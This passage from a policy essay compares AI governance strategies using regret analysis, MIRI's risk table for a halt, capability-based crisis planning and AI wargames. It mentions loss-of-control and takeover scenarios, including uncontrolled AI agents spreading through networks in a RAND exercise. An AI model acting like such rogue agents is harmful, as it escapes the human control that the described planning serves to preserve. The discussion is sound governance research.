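| C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 |

The weighted average uses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the worlds. For B it is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4, the highest of the three.

Regret is the gap between a model's score in a world and the best score that any model gets there. The best scores in the three worlds are 8, 7 and 6, so A's regrets are 3, 0 and 0, B's are 0, 2 and 5, and C's are 2, 1 and 4. Someone who wants the largest regret to be as small as possible chooses A.

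B is better for people who trust the probabilities and would accept a disaster in World 3, while A is better for people who do not trust the probabilities, which is the situation robustness was meant for. Calling B the best model is therefore incomplete without the rule and the weights.

Experts can reach some conclusions without agreeing on the exact probabilities. If World 1 stays twice as likely as World 2, A has a better average than B whenever the probability of World 3 is above about 21%. Experts who put that probability at 30% and experts who put it at 60% can therefore all choose A. C never has the best average, because it beats A only if the probability of World 1 is above one half and beats B only if that probability is below one third.

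When models are ranked by worst regret, removing one can change the order of the others. Without A, the best scores are 8, 6 and 2. B's worst regret falls to 1 and C's to 2, so B moves ahead of C even though neither model's scores have changed. Leaving a pause out of a comparison, as the LessWrong table did, could therefore reorder the remaining models.

The ranking is also sensitive to small differences in scoring. If the judges gave C a 3 in World 3 instead of a 2, C would tie with A on worst regret, and two judges can easily differ by one point.

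The practical lesson for most governments is to look for measures that help in many futures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends this and gives evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research as examples. It also warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029, as some company leaders expect.

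### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI's comparison has the firmest conclusion of any published so far. Barnett and Scher rate their four trajectories on four dangers, including "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck in a harmful condition such as a global dictatorship.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
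| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They conclude that every trajectory except the halt appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI repeated this conclusion in 2026 and called a global halt the only sufficient response.

A common criticism is that the table puts very different disasters side by side. Humanity could recover from a war or a terrorist attack, but not from extinction. This is a good objection to the word "unacceptable", because someone might accept a higher risk of war in exchange for a lower risk of extinction. But it does not affect first place, because the halt is rated at least as safe as every rival in every column and so wins whatever weights a reader chooses. The weights do matter for second place, because Threat of Sabotage is rated better than Light-Touch on loss of control and misuse but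 worse on war.

So the verdict depends on the ratings themselves. Barnett and Scher say that these are their own analysis and follow mainly from the general descriptions of the trajectories. They also list the beliefs behind their worldview and accept that their plans would change if these were badly wrong. Negating some of those beliefs shows which ones carry the verdict:

| Belief | What changes if it is false |
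|---|---|
| Giving AI the right goals is very hard | A race could have a human winner, and the US National Project's risk of losing control falls. Its risks of war and lock-in remain |
| Defensive technology often cannot keep up with attackers | Light-Touch becomes much safer from misuse |
| Governments can agree on a long halt | The halt's ratings describe something that will not happen |
| Inspectors and chip controls can enforce it | A secret project could finish first while everyone else has stopped |
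| Dangerous AI is years or decades away, not centuries | There is time to try gentler measures |

The beliefs about agreement and enforcement are the most open to challenge. Barnett and Scher define the Halt as a collectively enforced moratorium that lasts as long as safety requires. A moratorium that fits this definition has already succeeded, so its low risk ratings are to be expected. They list the difficulty of achieving such a moratorium separately, as a drawback, and it does not change the ratings.

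Suppose an attempt at a halt has a 30% chance of success, a successful halt carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a failed attempt leaves the world in Light-Touch with a 50% risk. The attempt then carries a risk of 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50%, or 36.5%. This is much better than settling for Light-Touch, but worse than a rival arrangement that governments would certainly adopt and that carries a 30% risk. MIRI's supporters can answer that nobody has found such a rival, and they may be right, but the table does not show that.

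Critics also doubt that a halt would last if a government feared its rivals more than it feared misaligned AI. Supporters reply that a treaty can make cheating less tempting and slower. Barnett and Scher call the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI its "breakout time". Having fewer advanced chips would lengthen that time and give inspectors a better chance of noticing the cheating.

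The ratings cover only dangers. "Fast economic benefit" appears among Light-Touch's advantages and "slow AI benefits" among the halt's drawbacks, but there is no column for benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon would want the ratings to include them.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares similar options without assuming that alignment is hard. It evaluates three strategies in the same set of scenarios, which differ in how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Cooperative development under national and international rules does best if there is plenty of time. A race by the United States and its allies becomes more attractive if time is fairly short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. A global moratorium does best if transformative AI is only two or three years away, or if alignment is very hard and there is not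 a lot of time.

Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible, though they consider the moratorium the hardest to achieve. They also start with roughly no preference among the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. Their result suggests that much of the disagreement over MIRI's ranking comes from different beliefs about which world we live in.

Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably answer that it doesn't require certainty that alignment is hard. If a misaligned superintelligence would be 50 times as bad as the delay, and a moratorium would prevent it, a 2% chance of misalignment is enough to justify the delay. This argument is weaker if the moratorium might become permanent, which would also deprive humanity of safe AI, or if it collapses into a faster race, the danger that Kokotajlo saw in Plan A.

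### From scenarios to capabilities

Governments can use scenarios without ranking whole models. Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what a state would have to be able to do in many different AI crises. They object to the usual method of predicting the most likely danger and preparing for that one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, and they worked badly against COVID-19.

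The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with hacking. For each class, the team chose three two-way distinctions, such as whether somebody intends the outcome, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Filling every combination in all four classes would give 32 scenarios. The library contains 28, or 29 according to one figure in the paper, so a few combinations have no scenario.

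The team then listed 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, for example containing AI systems that are already in use. Raters take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would using it cause?

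A government can apply different decision rules to the answers. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would help at least partly without causing severe harm. Despite its name, this rule does not measure regret as used for models A, B and C, because it does not compare the capability with the best alternative. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis.

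In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. Under the strict rule, containing AI systems already in use ranked highest, meeting the rule in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4%. Coordination helps a little in almost every scenario, while containment is decisive in a smaller number of them.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. The team estimated the gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for hacking, where existing institutions can do more.

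These figures illustrate the method and should not guide a budget. The team itself rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, while the full table would have 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to assign probabilities is not neutral, because the contents of the library then act as the weights.

Mengesha and colleagues criticise two parts of British planning. The government's security risk assessment requires an estimate of likelihood and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which excludes many of the surprises that AI might bring. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios look further ahead but describe possible worlds, not what the state must be able to do in them. This second criticism describes the scenarios fairly, though GO-Science left policy out on purpose, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that exploring possible worlds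 may be a necessary earlier step.

They also checked their library against the five British worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two. They take this as evidence that the resulting list of capabilities is robust to the government's own uncertainty. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a capability that is useful in two worlds may be a waste of money in the other three, and most of the library does not fit the slow-progress world "Slow Burn".

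Two of their recommendations take so little effort that they are worth following despite these doubts. Governments should decide now which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and check whether their contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would work in an emergency.

The method could also help judges compare governance models by asking which capabilities each model would provide and in how many scenarios they would matter. The supervised-chips model would provide a way to cut the power to declared data centres, whereas open global investment would mostly leave that to the host government. This comparison needs fewer invented events than a full story, but it assumes that officials would use their powers.

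### What role-playing can check

A game can test that assumption, because the players decide whether to use a power. In Intelligence Rising, teams play through possible AI futures. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of overseeing 43 games in four years. Players often broke their agreements, and no team delayed releasing an AI system because of safety concerns. Pauses often averted a catastrophe.

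The broken agreements are better evidence than the successful pauses. Players chose to defect, whereas the game's rules or facilitators decide whether an AI system escapes. If the designers believe that extra time makes AI safer, pauses will tend to work in their game. Even the defections are limited evidence, since players do not face voters, lose real money or have months to think. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge the facilitators' biases, which matter because the facilitators both ran and interpreted the games.

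*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that used the same crisis each time, with different people playing senior American security officials. The players first face a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it and are spreading through the world's computer networks.

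The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This matters for Threat of Sabotage, which works only if states know whom to blame. A government that mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese weapon might attack the country whose help it needed. Many players thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backups for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis.

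*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also ends with a list of capabilities and response plans, including better biological surveillance. Such lists could help check the ratings in capability-based planning, because players notice a missing power when they try to use it.

None of this ranks governance models yet. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best only after many more runs of the same scenario, but there should soon be enough. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

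According to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the role-playing game *Science 2030* is meant to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science. A wind tunnel is useful for comparing aircraft because it tests them all under the same conditions. A game comes close to this only if many groups face the same crisis and each group is randomly assigned a governance model.

Twenty groups could test one of the rules in the supervised-chips model, ten playing with a director who can stop a training run alone and ten with a director who needs the council's consent. The organisers would record how many groups stop the run in time. With 10 to 16 players per group and two hours per game, the experiment would take between 400 and 640 player-hours, well under what RAND had already done when Girven counted.

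The result might still be unclear. If eight groups with the independent director succeeded and only three of the others did, a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time even if the rule made no difference. A clearer result would support giving the director that power, but it would not show that supervised chips are better than a halt. The human players also could not play an AI system much cleverer than themselves.
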